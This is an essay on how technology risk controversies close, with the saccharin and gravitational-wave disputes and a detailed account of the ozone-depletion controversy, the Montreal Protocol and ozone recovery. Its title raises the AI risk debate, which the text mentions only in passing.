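# How Technology Controversies End, and Whether the AI Risk Debate Will End the Same Way

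## What it means for a controversy to close, and to close correctly

A technology controversy is a public dispute, with qualified people on more than one side, over whether a product or technique is dangerous. Ozone-depleting chemicals, leaded petrol, recombinant DNA, genetically modified crops and nuclear power each set one off, and the dispute over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe is going on now. Most such disputes eventually end. Sociologists, historians and philosophers of science have studied how they end since the 1970s, and have repeatedly found that the reasons had little to do with who was right. Anyone who wants to treat the end of a dispute as evidence about the danger therefore has to know what ended it.

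The dispute over saccharin is a small example of a controversy that stopped without being resolved. Constantin Fahlberg and Ira Remsen discovered the sweetener by accident in 1878, and it soon threatened sugar, an important source of revenue for European states. Vallverdú (2005), in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* ("How do controversies end?"), describes how governments began to ban saccharin on the ground that it upset the digestion, then put it back on sale when the First World War made sugar scarce. Bans returned between the wars, and the shortages of the Second World War removed them again. In 1923 a writer named Molinari remarked sourly that saccharin had stopped being harmful for the length of the war, and that obliging scientists would presumably now prove it toxic, to the benefit of the sugar makers and the taxman. The argument about digestion stopped because sugar was scarce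 and started again when sugar came back, though no one had won it.

Closure is the end of a controversy as a live dispute, whatever ended it and whether or not the answer was right. The definition has to be this broad because, as Beauchamp (1987) points out in *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, ordinary usage does not distinguish an ending that finally settles a matter from one that stops short of the truth. He treats closure as an outcome, separate from the process that led to it. Resolution is the narrower term, for closure in which the parties accept an answer because of evidence and argument. Saccharin's wartime closure was not a resolution. The dispute reopened in 1977, when the sweetener's safety came into question under the Delaney Clause, an American rule that required zero risk, and Vallverdú dates the end of the controversy to 2000.

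### How disputes end

Beauchamp's chapter appeared in *Scientific controversies*, a collection edited by Engelhardt and Caplan (1987). The collection grew out of a project that ran from 1978 to 1982 and involved more than thirty scholars. Beauchamp distinguishes five senses of closure. In another chapter, the philosopher Ernan McMullin distinguishes three kinds of ending. He calls it resolution when epistemic factors (evidence, argument and anything else that bears on truth) end the dispute, closure, in a narrow sense, when something else ends it, such as a new law, and abandonment when the participants lose interest or die. The table compares the two lists, as Vallverdú reports them, with four routes that suit disputes about danger.

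| Beauchamp's sense | What ends the dispute | McMullin's term | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | An argument that meets the standards of evidence and decides the matter | Resolution | Consensus, at its best |
| Consensus | The parties accept some results as good enough, without a decisive argument | No separate term | Consensus |
| Procedure | Someone completes a procedure fixed in advance for ending the dispute | Closure, if a law or ruling does it | Regulation |
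| Natural death | The participants move on to other problems | Abandonment | Exhaustion |
| Negotiation | The parties strike a bargain that serves their interests | Closure | Regulation, or capture if one side dictates the bargain |

A controversy closes by consensus when the recognised experts agree, for good reasons or bad. It closes by regulation when a body with authority adopts a rule or ruling, even if the factual question stays open. The sociologist Allan Mazur said that a public scientific controversy closes once the political system has taken a position, whether or not the scientists have settled anything. A controversy closes by exhaustion when attention, money or opponents run out.

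Neither list has a separate entry for closure by capture, in which a party with a stake controls the research, the experts or the regulator. McMullin's narrow sense of closure comes nearest. Capture deserves its own name because it can be mistaken for any of the other kinds of closure, since a captured expert community still produces a consensus and a captured regulator still issues rules. A personal stake can have a similar effect on a small scale. Around 1907 Harvey Wiley, the leading American toxicologist of his day, told President Theodore Roosevelt that saccharin was injurious. Roosevelt, whose doctor gave it to him every day, replied, "Anybody who says saccharin is injurious to health is an idiot", and saccharin stayed on the American market.

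Vallverdú adds a kind of ending that neither Beauchamp nor McMullin includes. In what he calls mimetic closure, one authority adopts another's verdict without checking it. In 1969 the US Food and Drug Administration banned cyclamate, another artificial sweetener, after experiments on rats. Within 72 hours, Sweden and Finland were preparing to follow without running their own tests. Elsewhere in Europe the decision varied with industrial interests and toxicological tradition, so soft drinks containing cyclamate stayed on sale in Spain after Britain had banned it. When five countries make the same decision, four may have copied the first, in which case an outsider who counts countries will overestimate the evidence.

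An analyst's approach partly determines which of these endings they find. *Scientific Knowledge, Controversy, and Public Decision-Making* (Martin and Richards, 1995) sorts studies of controversies into four approaches, each with its own standard explanation of closure. Positivists credit superior knowledge. Analysts of group politics credit more money and allies and greater political skill. Constructivists, who study how scientists certify a claim as knowledge, credit persuasion and networking within the scientific community. Structural analysts credit the dominance of a class, a profession or some other large power structure.

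Martin and Richards use the example of the chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron, who claimed that ten grams or more of vitamin C a day could control cancer or relieve its symptoms. Two randomised trials at the Mayo Clinic, in 1979 and 1985, found no benefit. A positivist says that the trials settled the matter and asks only why Pauling would not give up. Martin and Richards answer that the trials did not test what Pauling and Cameron had claimed, and that the cancer profession closed the dispute by denying Pauling a platform and blocking further trials. Both accounts could be partly right. But neither approach can establish whether the way the dispute ended is evidence that the orthodox answer is correct, because the positivist assumes from the start that it is, and the constructivist, who explains true and false beliefs in the same way as a matter of method, does not ask.

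### Why evidence alone does not close a dispute

Constructivists have a serious argument for leaving truth out of an account of closure, and the sociologist Harry Collins supplied its most influential version. *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2018) looks back on this argument, which he began developing in 1975 and later named the experimenters' regress. Scientists usually check a disputed finding by repeating the experiment. Experiments take skill, and much of that skill is tacit, so the only dependable sign that someone has done one properly is that it gives the right result. When the dispute is about what the right result is, scientists need to know the result to tell which apparatus works, but they need a working apparatus to find the result.

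Collins's case was the search for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space predicted by Einstein's general theory of relativity. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland hung a large aluminium bar in a vacuum, insulated it from outside vibration and attached crystals that turned the bar's ringing into an electrical signal. In 1969 he claimed about seven detections a day. Theorists doubted him at once, since sources that gave off so much radiation would soon burn up the universe. Weber improved the design by comparing two bars in different places, then shifting one bar's record in time to see how many coincidences chance would produce.

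Six other groups built detectors, and none found the waves. According to *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's notes on Collins's chapter about the episode, Weber found fault with all six experiments, and even his critics found fault with five. When Collins asked physicists whom they believed and why, their reasons included the size and prestige of an experimenter's university, his nationality, his past failures and his style of presenting results. One physicist, discussing an experiment, admitted that he could not "pick it apart as carefully as I'd like".

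According to Collins, a campaign by a physicist he calls Q tipped the balance against Weber. Q decided that an ordinary paper reporting no waves "would have just sunk without trace", and published a forceful attack that pulled the scattered negative results together. By about 1975, Collins (2011) recalled in an interview, no one believed Weber, who held to his claim until he died in 2000. Only a few people's opinions counted. Collins calls such a group, the specialists whose work and judgement decide a technical dispute, the core set.

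Weber's critics seemed to have a way out of the regress. They fired electrostatic pulses of known strength into their bars, persuaded Weber to do the same with his, and found that their detectors were at least as sensitive. Collins thinks Weber conceded too much by agreeing. The test assumes that a pulse applied to one end of a bar is an adequate substitute for a wave that acts on the whole bar, and Collins notes that Weber could have defended his claim for longer by rejecting that assumption. According to Nautilus, Weber also suggested that gravitational waves might release energy frozen into the detectors' metal, far more than standard theory allowed for, which would make the bars more sensitive than anyone supposed.

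The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin has been Collins's most persistent critic. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, a later paper on the dispute, describes Franklin's position that calibration is a reasonable way to validate a result however one interprets it, so physicists can judge an instrument without first deciding whether the waves exist. Feiten raises a simpler objection, that scientists who use unscientific criteria may also have scientific ones available. Collins denies ever saying that Weber's critics behaved irrationally or that replication is impossible.

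Collins makes the fairly modest claim that data are not decisive in the short term, so long as some scientists are ready to argue against a given reading of them. He leaves open whether nature forces the right answer in the long run. Since 1981 he has kept reality out of his explanations purely as a rule of method, because an analyst who can always say "they believed it because it was true" will stop investigating too early. He held to the rule even after 14 September 2015, when a detector that can register a change of one ten-thousandth of a proton's width over four kilometres picked up gravitational waves. He admits that within three days he was calling the signal "the real thing". For him, the sociologist's question is still why nobody in the mainstream doubts this detection when they doubted all the earlier ones.

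The 2015 detection of gravitational waves did not vindicate Weber, because it took a detector vastly more sensitive than his bars. Even if we accept the regress in full, it does not show that the 1975 verdict was insensitive to the facts. If waves as strong as those Weber reported had been arriving seven times a day, six groups with detectors about as good as his would very probably have recorded some of them, and Q would not have had so many negative results to collect. Logic did not compel the physicists to agree when they did, and social pressure hurried them along, but they would probably have reached the opposite conclusion in a world with strong waves. Collins has shown that closure depends on people as well as data, but this does not settle whether the physicists would have reached a different verdict if the data had been different.

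The regress is worse in disputes over danger, because the effect is often small, slow to appear and hard to separate from other causes. When a study finds no harm, the substance may be safe or the study may be poor. With saccharin, for example, the original manufacturing method left up to 31 different impurities in the product and a rival method left up to 23. Toxicologists later suspected one impurity of causing the cancers that some experiments had found. Many papers didn't state which form of saccharin the researchers had used or how it was made, so two laboratories that got opposite results could each blame the other's sample.

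It is also harder to say who belongs to the core set in such disputes. For gravitational waves, the core set was whoever had built a detector, but in a dispute over a food additive, toxicologists, epidemiologists, regulators and patients all have some claim to belong. Collins and Evans, in *Third Wave of Science Studies*, accept that technical decisions should draw on more people than the certified experts, but complain that their field has never worked out how many more.

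### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

The philosopher Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that if knowledge is the best explanation of experts' agreement, an outsider with no independent way to check them may infer that they know. This requires ruling out three other explanations.

A consensus can fall short of knowledge in three ways. The first is luck. Someone who reads a stopped watch at the moment it happens to be right has a true belief but not knowledge, since the same method would have given a false belief a minute later. The second is what Miller calls epistemic misfortune, where the evidence is misleading or a shared bias keeps everyone from seeing what is wrong. The third is a consensus that people form for reasons other than truth, and would have formed whether the view was true or not. His example is the US National Academy of Sciences' 1956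 report on the biological effects of atomic radiation. The geneticists who drafted it hid serious disagreements about what dose was safe because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty.

A large and varied group can agree on a falsehood even when its members have different biases. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, when the cause was a bacterium. The error persisted for several unrelated reasons. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory in 1954, and the theory's defenders had lower standing. Accepted physiology suggested that nothing could live in such an acidic place. Drug companies had every reason to prefer a chronic illness that needed antacids for years to an infection that one course of antibiotics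 would cure. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium and cured himself with antibiotics to support the bacterial theory. He and his colleague Robin Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

Miller's conditions are meant to guard against these problems. The parties must share the same standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms, so that they agree in substance and not only in wording. (He cites the 1994 Cairo conference on population, where the consensus held partly because phrases such as "reproductive rights" stayed open to interpretation.) Varied lines of evidence must all seem to support the view, with no contrary evidence ignored or suppressed. The people who agree must also be socially diverse, in both their backgrounds and their funding.

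He defends this last condition with a thought experiment that amounts to a test for capture. In it, there is a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, backed by epidemiology, chemical studies of how smoke changes in open air, and other work with no obvious flaw in common. We then learn that tobacco companies paid for all of it. This changes the best explanation of the agreement, even though the evidence is the same.

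The conditions can be met to different degrees, and Miller grants that a consensus can satisfy them and still be wrong. They are also hard for an outsider to check, because that means finding out who paid whom and which results were never published. But they work reasonably well when applied in hindsight to the ulcer case, because there was contrary evidence on the margins of the field and the profession had dismissed it.

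### The truth-tracking test

Miller discusses a proposal by the philosopher Alvin Goldman that is simpler than Miller's own conditions and more useful for judging closures. Under Goldman's proposal, one expert's agreement with another supports a claim only to the extent that the agreement is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Miller faults Goldman for requiring experts to reach their views independently, since people who argue with each other often do better than people working alone. That objection doesn't affect the comparison of likelihoods, which applies to any ending, including those in which no experts agreed on anything.

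A closure tracks the truth if the dispute would probably have ended differently had the facts been different. For a dispute about a dangerous technology the question becomes: would it have ended differently had the danger been real? As a ratio:

P(closes as "safe" if safe) / P(closes as "safe" if dangerous)

A ratio of 1 means the ending is no evidence either way about whether the product is safe. The ratio for saccharin's return to the shops in 1914–18 must have been close to 1, since sugar would have been just as short whether or not saccharin harmed the stomach. The higher the ratio, the more a "safe" verdict should reassure us. The ratio can fall below 1 if makers of dangerous products fight harder for a "safe" verdict than makers of safe ones do, and the verdict is then a mild reason to worry.

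A "safe" verdict is stronger evidence when dangerous technologies rarely receive one. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 technologies are dangerous and that 90% of the 900 safe ones, or 810, are judged safe. If 60% of the dangerous ones are also judged safe, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5, and 60 of the 870 technologies judged safe are dangerous. The verdict has lowered the probability of danger only from 10% to 6.9%. If just 5% of the dangerous ones are judged safe, the ratio is 18, and 5 of the 815 judged safe are dangerous, or 0.6%.

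The same figures give the chance that a technology is dangerous when it has not closed as "safe". Under the lax process, 40 dangerous technologies and 90 safe ones have not closed as "safe", so the chance is about 31%. Under the strict process it is about 51%. On these numbers, a failure to reassure would also be evidence of danger, and stronger evidence the better the process, though people tend to hear it as mere delay or fuss.

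The numerator is the same in both cases, so all the difference comes from the denominator, the chance that the process would have passed a dangerous technology. Nobody can determine that chance from a single dispute. It has to be estimated by examining whether anyone searched where the harm would have appeared, who paid for the search, whether a bad result could have reached the public, and whether the verdict came before the harm had time to show. When a controversy closes by consensus, Miller's three conditions are in effect ways of guessing the denominator.

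How a controversy ends does not by itself determine how strongly the ending counts as evidence about the danger. If opponents give up from exhaustion, a long silence afterward is still some evidence of safety, provided that a real danger would have caused accidents and accidents would have brought the opponents back. A regulation may follow careful testing or a phone call from a minister. Asking whether a controversy would have ended the same way had the danger been real means changing only the danger and keeping the institutions, money and personalities the same. Even an honest process will miss a danger that leaves no trace during the dispute.

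A correct answer doesn't show that the process behind it would have caught an error, as the illustrative figures make clear. The lax process passes most of the dangerous technologies, yet 93% of its "safe" verdicts are correct, compared with 99.4% under the strict process. Both records look good because most of the technologies were safe to begin with. A long list of scares that came to nothing is therefore weak evidence that the process works. The important difference is in how the two processes handle dangerous technologies, so we can learn more from a dispute that closed on the wrong answer, as the one over leaded petrol did, than from another false alarm.

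## Ozone depletion: a dispute that an unexpected measurement ended

The dispute over the ozone layer ran from 1974 to about 1988. It ended when most atmospheric scientists, most governments and the largest manufacturer accepted the same answer, largely because of measurements. That is about as close to resolution as technology disputes get. But a few years earlier the dispute had nearly ended with a much more reassuring answer, based on a method that could not have revealed the danger.

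Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. A layer of it, mostly 15 to 30 kilometres up in the stratosphere, absorbs the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation, which can cause skin cancer. Scientists suspected chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, of depleting this layer. A General Motors team under Thomas Midgley developed CFCs in 1928 to replace refrigerants whose leaks poisoned people.

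### The chemistry and the first objections

CFCs don't burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing. By the early 1970s manufacturers were making roughly 800,000 tonnes a year for spray cans, foams, refrigerators and air conditioners. Because CFCs are so inert, nothing removed them once they escaped. The British chemist James Lovelock sampled the air from a ship sailing to Antarctica and back in 1971–72 and found one of the compounds everywhere along the route, though he saw no hazard in it. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wondered where the CFCs would end up and gave their answer in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* (1974).

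CFCs do not dissolve in rain, the common gases of the lower atmosphere do not attack them, and sunlight near the ground lacks the short wavelengths that could split them. They therefore last for decades, long enough for air currents to carry them into the stratosphere. High enough up, they meet the harsher ultraviolet light that ozone keeps from the ground, and it breaks off a chlorine atom:

CFCl₃ + ultraviolet light → CFCl₂ + Cl

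The free chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide then loses that oxygen to a loose oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

When we add the last two lines, the chlorine cancels and leaves O + O₃ → 2 O₂. The chlorine atom is a catalyst because it comes out unchanged and can react again. One atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it sinks back to the lower atmosphere and rain washes it out.

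Most of the chlorine in the stratosphere is held in two compounds that do not destroy ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, and is released only slowly. Every estimate of the damage therefore depended on the rates of dozens of reactions, which chemists were still measuring. CFCs already in the air would also keep rising into the stratosphere for decades after a ban, so waiting to see a loss before acting would commit the world to a larger one.

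DuPont, the largest producer, and the rest of the industry objected that this was a theory run on a computer, and that nobody had observed chlorine from CFCs in the stratosphere or any ozone loss. They also argued that volcanoes and sea spray put far more chlorine into the air than factories did, and that the atmosphere might involve reactions nobody had thought of. The volcano argument was weak, because rain removes most natural chlorine before it reaches the stratosphere. The objection about missing observations was fair in 1974 but weaker by 1977, after James Anderson's balloon-borne instruments had found chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere.

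The argument about unknown reactions was reasonable. In 1976 Rowland and Molina themselves helped show that chlorine nitrate formed more readily than they had assumed. The first calculations that included this predicted so much less ozone loss that the US National Academy of Sciences delayed its report for months. But the industry assumed that missing chemistry would make the problem smaller.

DuPont told Congress in 1974, and newspaper readers in 1975, that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer.

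The Academy's report, published in September 1976, concluded that some regulation would almost certainly become necessary, but that the government could wait up to two years for better measurements. The *New York Times* reported that scientists backed curbs on aerosols, while the *Washington Post* reported that they opposed a ban. Federal agencies went ahead with regulation anyway. In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to act on substances that might "reasonably be anticipated" to harm the stratosphere, a standard well short of proof. In 1978 the agencies banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans.

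Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, and CFCs were easy to replace there because hydrocarbon propellants were cheaper, pumps and roll-ons worked well enough, and many shoppers had already switched. Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar bans, while most of Europe did much less. For many people the American ban closed the controversy, although it did not cover refrigerants, foams or solvents. World production dipped, then climbed back towards its old peak by the mid-1980s as those other uses grew.

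### Four estimates and a fading issue

Academy committees returned to the question three more times. Each time they estimated how much of the world's ozone would eventually disappear if CFC releases continued at roughly their current rate, a loss that would take most of a century to develop.

The 1976 estimate of ozone loss was about 7%, with a range of 2% to 20%. In 1979 it rose to 16.5%, mainly because laboratory work had shown that one reaction between nitrogen and hydrogen compounds ran many times faster than modelers had assumed. In 1982 it fell to between 5% and 9%, after new measurements showed less of the hydroxyl radical, the molecule that frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride. By 1984 it was 2% to 4%. Models that also allowed for rising carbon dioxide and methane, which offset some of the loss, gave even smaller figures.

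A non-specialist reading the four reports in order would reasonably have concluded that the scare was fading, as many specialists and officials did. DuPont had stopped looking for substitutes around 1981, the Reagan administration's EPA had let a proposal to cap CFC production lapse, and the press had mostly moved on. By 1984 the ozone layer was hardly an issue, though Rowland kept warning about it to shrinking audiences.

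The comfortable reading was wrong in two ways. It relied on a low figure that assumed flat production, when production was growing. More seriously, it treated four estimates as independent evidence, although all four came from one family of models, in which gases reacted only with other gases. The error ranges reflected doubt about the speed of known reactions, so they could not show that the models left out a whole class of reactions. Applying Miller's condition that a consensus should rest on varied lines of evidence would have given warning of this problem, because the successive committees had varied the inputs but not the method.

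The 1984 models do badly on the truth-tracking test. They would have predicted an ozone loss of 2% to 4% whether or not chlorine could destroy ozone quickly over the poles, because they did not represent the polar process. Ozone over Antarctica was already disappearing each spring by then. An official who decided that year that the question was settled would have had almost no evidence for doing so, despite ten years of competent research.

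### The measurement at Halley Bay

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley Bay station since 1957 with a Dobson spectrophotometer, which compares how strongly two wavelengths of ultraviolet light reach the ground. The results are given in Dobson units, 100 of which equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. In the 1960s the October average at Halley was around 300 units. In the early 1980s the readings were so low that Joseph Farman, who ran the programme, doubted the instrument and had another sent out, which also gave low readings.

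Farman and his colleagues Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin published the record in *Nature* in May 1985. By October 1984, about 40% of the ozone over Halley was gone. The Academy's 2% to 4% was a forecast of the average worldwide loss some time in the next century, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but no model had predicted a loss near this size over any region.

Others had come close to finding the hole first. Shigeru Chubachi measured unusually low ozone at Japan's Syowa station in 1982 and reported it at a conference in Greece two years later, but his record was too short to show a trend. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite passed over the hole every spring. Its software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units as probable errors. NASA's scientists noticed a cluster of flags and checked them against the ground station at the South Pole, whose figures looked normal because they were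 wrong. The popular story that the computer simply threw the data away is a little unfair to them. The satellite record soon confirmed that the loss covered an area larger than the United States.

The models had missed it because of clouds. In the polar winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, seals off the air over Antarctica, which becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate barely react with each other as gases. On the surface of a cloud particle they react readily, and give off molecular chlorine:

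HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine builds up in the dark. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the molecules, and the chlorine atoms destroy ozone all at once. The nitric acid stays in the particles, so little nitrogen is left in the air to turn the chlorine back into chlorine nitrate. Susan Solomon of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), with Rowland and two others, proposed this mechanism in 1986. The mechanism was still incomplete, because the 1974 cycle needs loose oxygen atoms and the lower polar stratosphere has few of them in early spring. Luisa and Mario Molina then showed in the laboratory that two chlorine monoxide molecules can join and that sunlight can break up the pair, which frees both chlorine atoms without any loose oxygen.

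### Three explanations and one set of flights

Farman's paper attributed the ozone loss to chlorine, but the measurements alone did not show the cause. Some meteorologists thought the cause was air movement rather than chemistry. They suggested that sunlight warmed the polar air in spring, making it rise, and that ozone-poor air came up from below to replace it. Another group suspected the sun. Solar activity had peaked around 1980, and high-energy radiation makes nitrogen oxides in the upper atmosphere, which can also destroy ozone if they sink far enough.

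Unlike the successive model estimates, these explanations differed in ways that instruments could check, since they implied different mixtures of gases inside the hole.

| Explanation | What the air in the hole should contain | What instruments found |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine released on polar clouds | Much chlorine monoxide, little nitrogen oxide | Chlorine monoxide more than a hundred times its normal level, little nitrogen oxide |
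| Rising air | Much nitrous oxide, a long-lived gas from the lower atmosphere | Little nitrous oxide, a sign that the air had been sinking |
| The solar cycle | Much nitrogen oxide | Little nitrogen oxide |

In 1986 Solomon led an expedition to the McMurdo base that found high chlorine monoxide and very little nitrogen dioxide. These findings counted against the solar theory, but the measurements were made from the ground, and the meteorologists weren't persuaded. In August and September 1987 NASA and its partners flew two aircraft into the hole from Punta Arenas in southern Chile. One was an ER-2, a research version of the U-2 spy plane, which could reach the altitude where the ozone was disappearing. It carried Anderson's chlorine monoxide instrument and an ozone sensor.

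When the plane crossed into the vortex on 23 August, its instruments measured chlorine monoxide that was already high and ozone that was still near normal. By 16 September, after more than three weeks of returning sunlight, the ozone inside had dropped by more than half. The two records were now nearly mirror images, with ozone falling where chlorine monoxide jumped, even in small fluctuations along the edge of the vortex.

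The strongest evidence for the chemical theory was that chlorine was high first and ozone fell a few weeks later. The theory required that order, and rising air would not easily produce it. A correlation on a single day would have been weaker evidence, because it might have come from two kinds of air that happened to sit next to each other. At reaction rates measured in the laboratory, there was also roughly enough chlorine monoxide to destroy the ozone as fast as it was vanishing.

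The rival camps had agreed beforehand on what gas measurements each theory predicted, and both could trust a nitrous oxide reading without knowing which theory was right. The dispute therefore avoided the experimenters' regress that Collins described. The meteorologists had been partly right, since the hole needs a cold, isolated vortex and its size varies with the weather, but chlorine was the reason ozone had begun to vanish in that vortex.

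### A treaty ahead of the science

On 16 September 1987, the day of that flight, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by about the end of the century. Poorer countries had ten more years to comply.

The delegates did not have the aircraft results, which NASA announced two weeks later. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in his memoir *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that they did not rely on the hole at all, because nobody could yet say what had caused it. They had a 1986 international assessment that projected ozone losses of about 9% in the second half of the twenty-first century, evidence that CFCs were accumulating fast in the air, and the prospect that production would keep growing. The hole surely made the public more receptive to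 limits. American producers had also dropped their opposition to international limits in 1986, and the EPA was under a court-supervised deadline to decide whether the United States would regulate CFCs on its own.

The Protocol was therefore a regulation made under uncertainty, and its signing was fairly weak evidence that the danger was real. If the aircraft had found rising air and no chlorine, countries would already have signed it. But the treaty unusually required the parties to review the science at least every four years and adjust the controls to match.

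In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, more than a hundred scientists whom NASA had convened to re-examine the ground and satellite records, reported that ozone over the populated latitudes of the northern hemisphere had fallen by between 1.7% and 3% from 1969 to 1986, with larger losses in winter. The northern loss was bigger than models had predicted for that date. The panel attributed the Antarctic hole mainly to man-made chlorine. In London in 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries to 1996.

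Governments adopted the first rule while the factual dispute was still open, and the final rule after the evidence came in. People cite the Montreal treaty both as proof that governments needn't wait for certainty, which fits the first rule, and as proof that politics follows science, which fits the final one.

A few dissenters held out. In September 1995 a US House subcommittee held hearings at which sceptics accused scientists of exaggerating the evidence, and some members of Congress wanted to repeal the ban. A few weeks later Molina, Rowland and the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The objections never regained much standing among atmospheric scientists.

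### Why DuPont gave up CFCs

In February 1988 three senators wrote to DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, to remind him of the company's old promise. He replied on 4 March that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. The Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available.

The most obvious explanation is that the evidence changed the company's mind. The timing supports this, since the company had held its position for fourteen years and changed it within ten days of a particular scientific finding. Its own scientists had also followed the panel's work closely, and its promise to stop went well beyond the 50% cut that the Protocol required. A company interested only in easy profit might have preferred to keep selling its quota, because a cap on supply would have raised the price of the remaining CFCs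 and given their makers a windfall, which Congress took steps to tax in 1989.

James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe give a commercial account in *There's money in the air* (1997). CFCs were an old product with many makers and thin margins, and accounted for only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. The likely replacements would sell for several times the price, and few companies had the chemists to develop them. A ban in the United States alone would have put DuPont at a disadvantage to its European rivals, but a worldwide ban would have forced every customer to switch. In 1986 DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. It restarted its research that year, before anyone had explained the ozone hole.

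Each account explains something the other misses. The commercial one explains why DuPont could concede and why it preferred global rules to national ones. It does not explain the timing very well, because the commercial advantages were the same on 4 March 1988 as on 24 March. It also gives little support to the stronger rumour that DuPont manufactured the scare to sell new refrigerants, since the company fought the theory for more than a decade and had abandoned its search for substitutes when the issue seemed to be over.

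Substitutes complicate the truth-tracking test because they make a warning easier to accept whether or not it is true. Here they raised the chance that a true warning would win, but they could also help a false one. If a firm stands to gain from replacing its own product, its agreement that the product is dangerous is weaker evidence than agreement from a firm with nothing to sell instead. DuPont's conversion is therefore weak evidence that CFCs destroy ozone. The scientific case rests instead on the flights and the ground records, which DuPont did not control. If chlorine had been harmless to polar ozone, the ER-2 would have found either little chlorine monoxide or plenty of it with the ozone intact, and the meteorologists would probably have won the argument over the hole. The treaty might have survived for a while, but the review that turned a 50% cut into a ban would have had much less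 evidence to act on.

The hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that replaced many CFCs contain no chlorine, so they do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases. In 2016, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali to phase them down.

### Checking the verdict against the sky

The theory made a further prediction after the dispute was over. If chlorine from CFCs caused the hole, taking chlorine out of the air should slowly close it. Governments have so far phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty. The level of those substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the hole, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization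 (WMO).

The hole has not shrunk smoothly. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades. At its worst, on 29 September, it was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average maximum of 50.1 million for 1990–2010, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. Between 7 September and 13 October it covered 25 million square kilometres on average, more than twice the area of the United States, and it peaked at about 90% of the record set in 2000, according to NOAA (2026).

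NOAA's scientists attribute the 2026 hole to the weather. The large-scale atmospheric waves that normally rise from below and disturb the polar vortex were especially weak in August and September. The strongest winds stayed several degrees of latitude further from the Pole than usual and enclosed a larger area of cold air. Ozone loss within the hole was less severe than in the record years. Paul Newman of the University of Maryland estimates that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their year-2000 levels.

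Scientists can test whether a small ozone hole reflects recovery and a large one reflects the weather, because they measure winds, temperatures and chlorine separately from ozone. Decades of falling chlorine with no rise in ozone, after allowing for temperature, would be a serious problem for the theory. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) looked for the pattern of recovery, by month and altitude, that a fall in ozone-depleting chemicals should produce and that weather or greenhouse gases would not easily produce, and found it in the satellite record.

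Recovery has been slower than scientists first projected. Suzanne Paulson of the University of California, Los Angeles, said in *The hole in the ozone layer is healing* (Kovac, Scientific American, 2026) that the hole had not got worse in recent years, but that for the most part she had seen no major improvement. The 2022 international assessment put the expected recovery date 17 years later than the 2006 assessment had. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* attributes part of the delay to better estimates of how long ozone-depleting chemicals last in the air, and part to higher emissions than expected, some of them leaks from old equipment.

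The 2022 assessment projected that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The WMO and UN Environment Programme have published the Executive Summary of their 2026 assessment, and the full volume is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). In November NOAA's scientists still expected recovery later this century.

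One source of delay is the Protocol's exemption for ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. Negotiators allowed it because they expected feedstock use to decline and only about 0.5% to escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that both expectations were wrong. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% now escapes. At current rates this would delay recovery in the middle latitudes by seven years, with a range of six to eleven, to about 2073. That date implies recovery in 2066 without the delay, while the 2022 assessment gave 2040 for ozone outside the polar regions, so the two evidently use different measures of recovery. The length of the delay is therefore a safer figure to rely on than the date.

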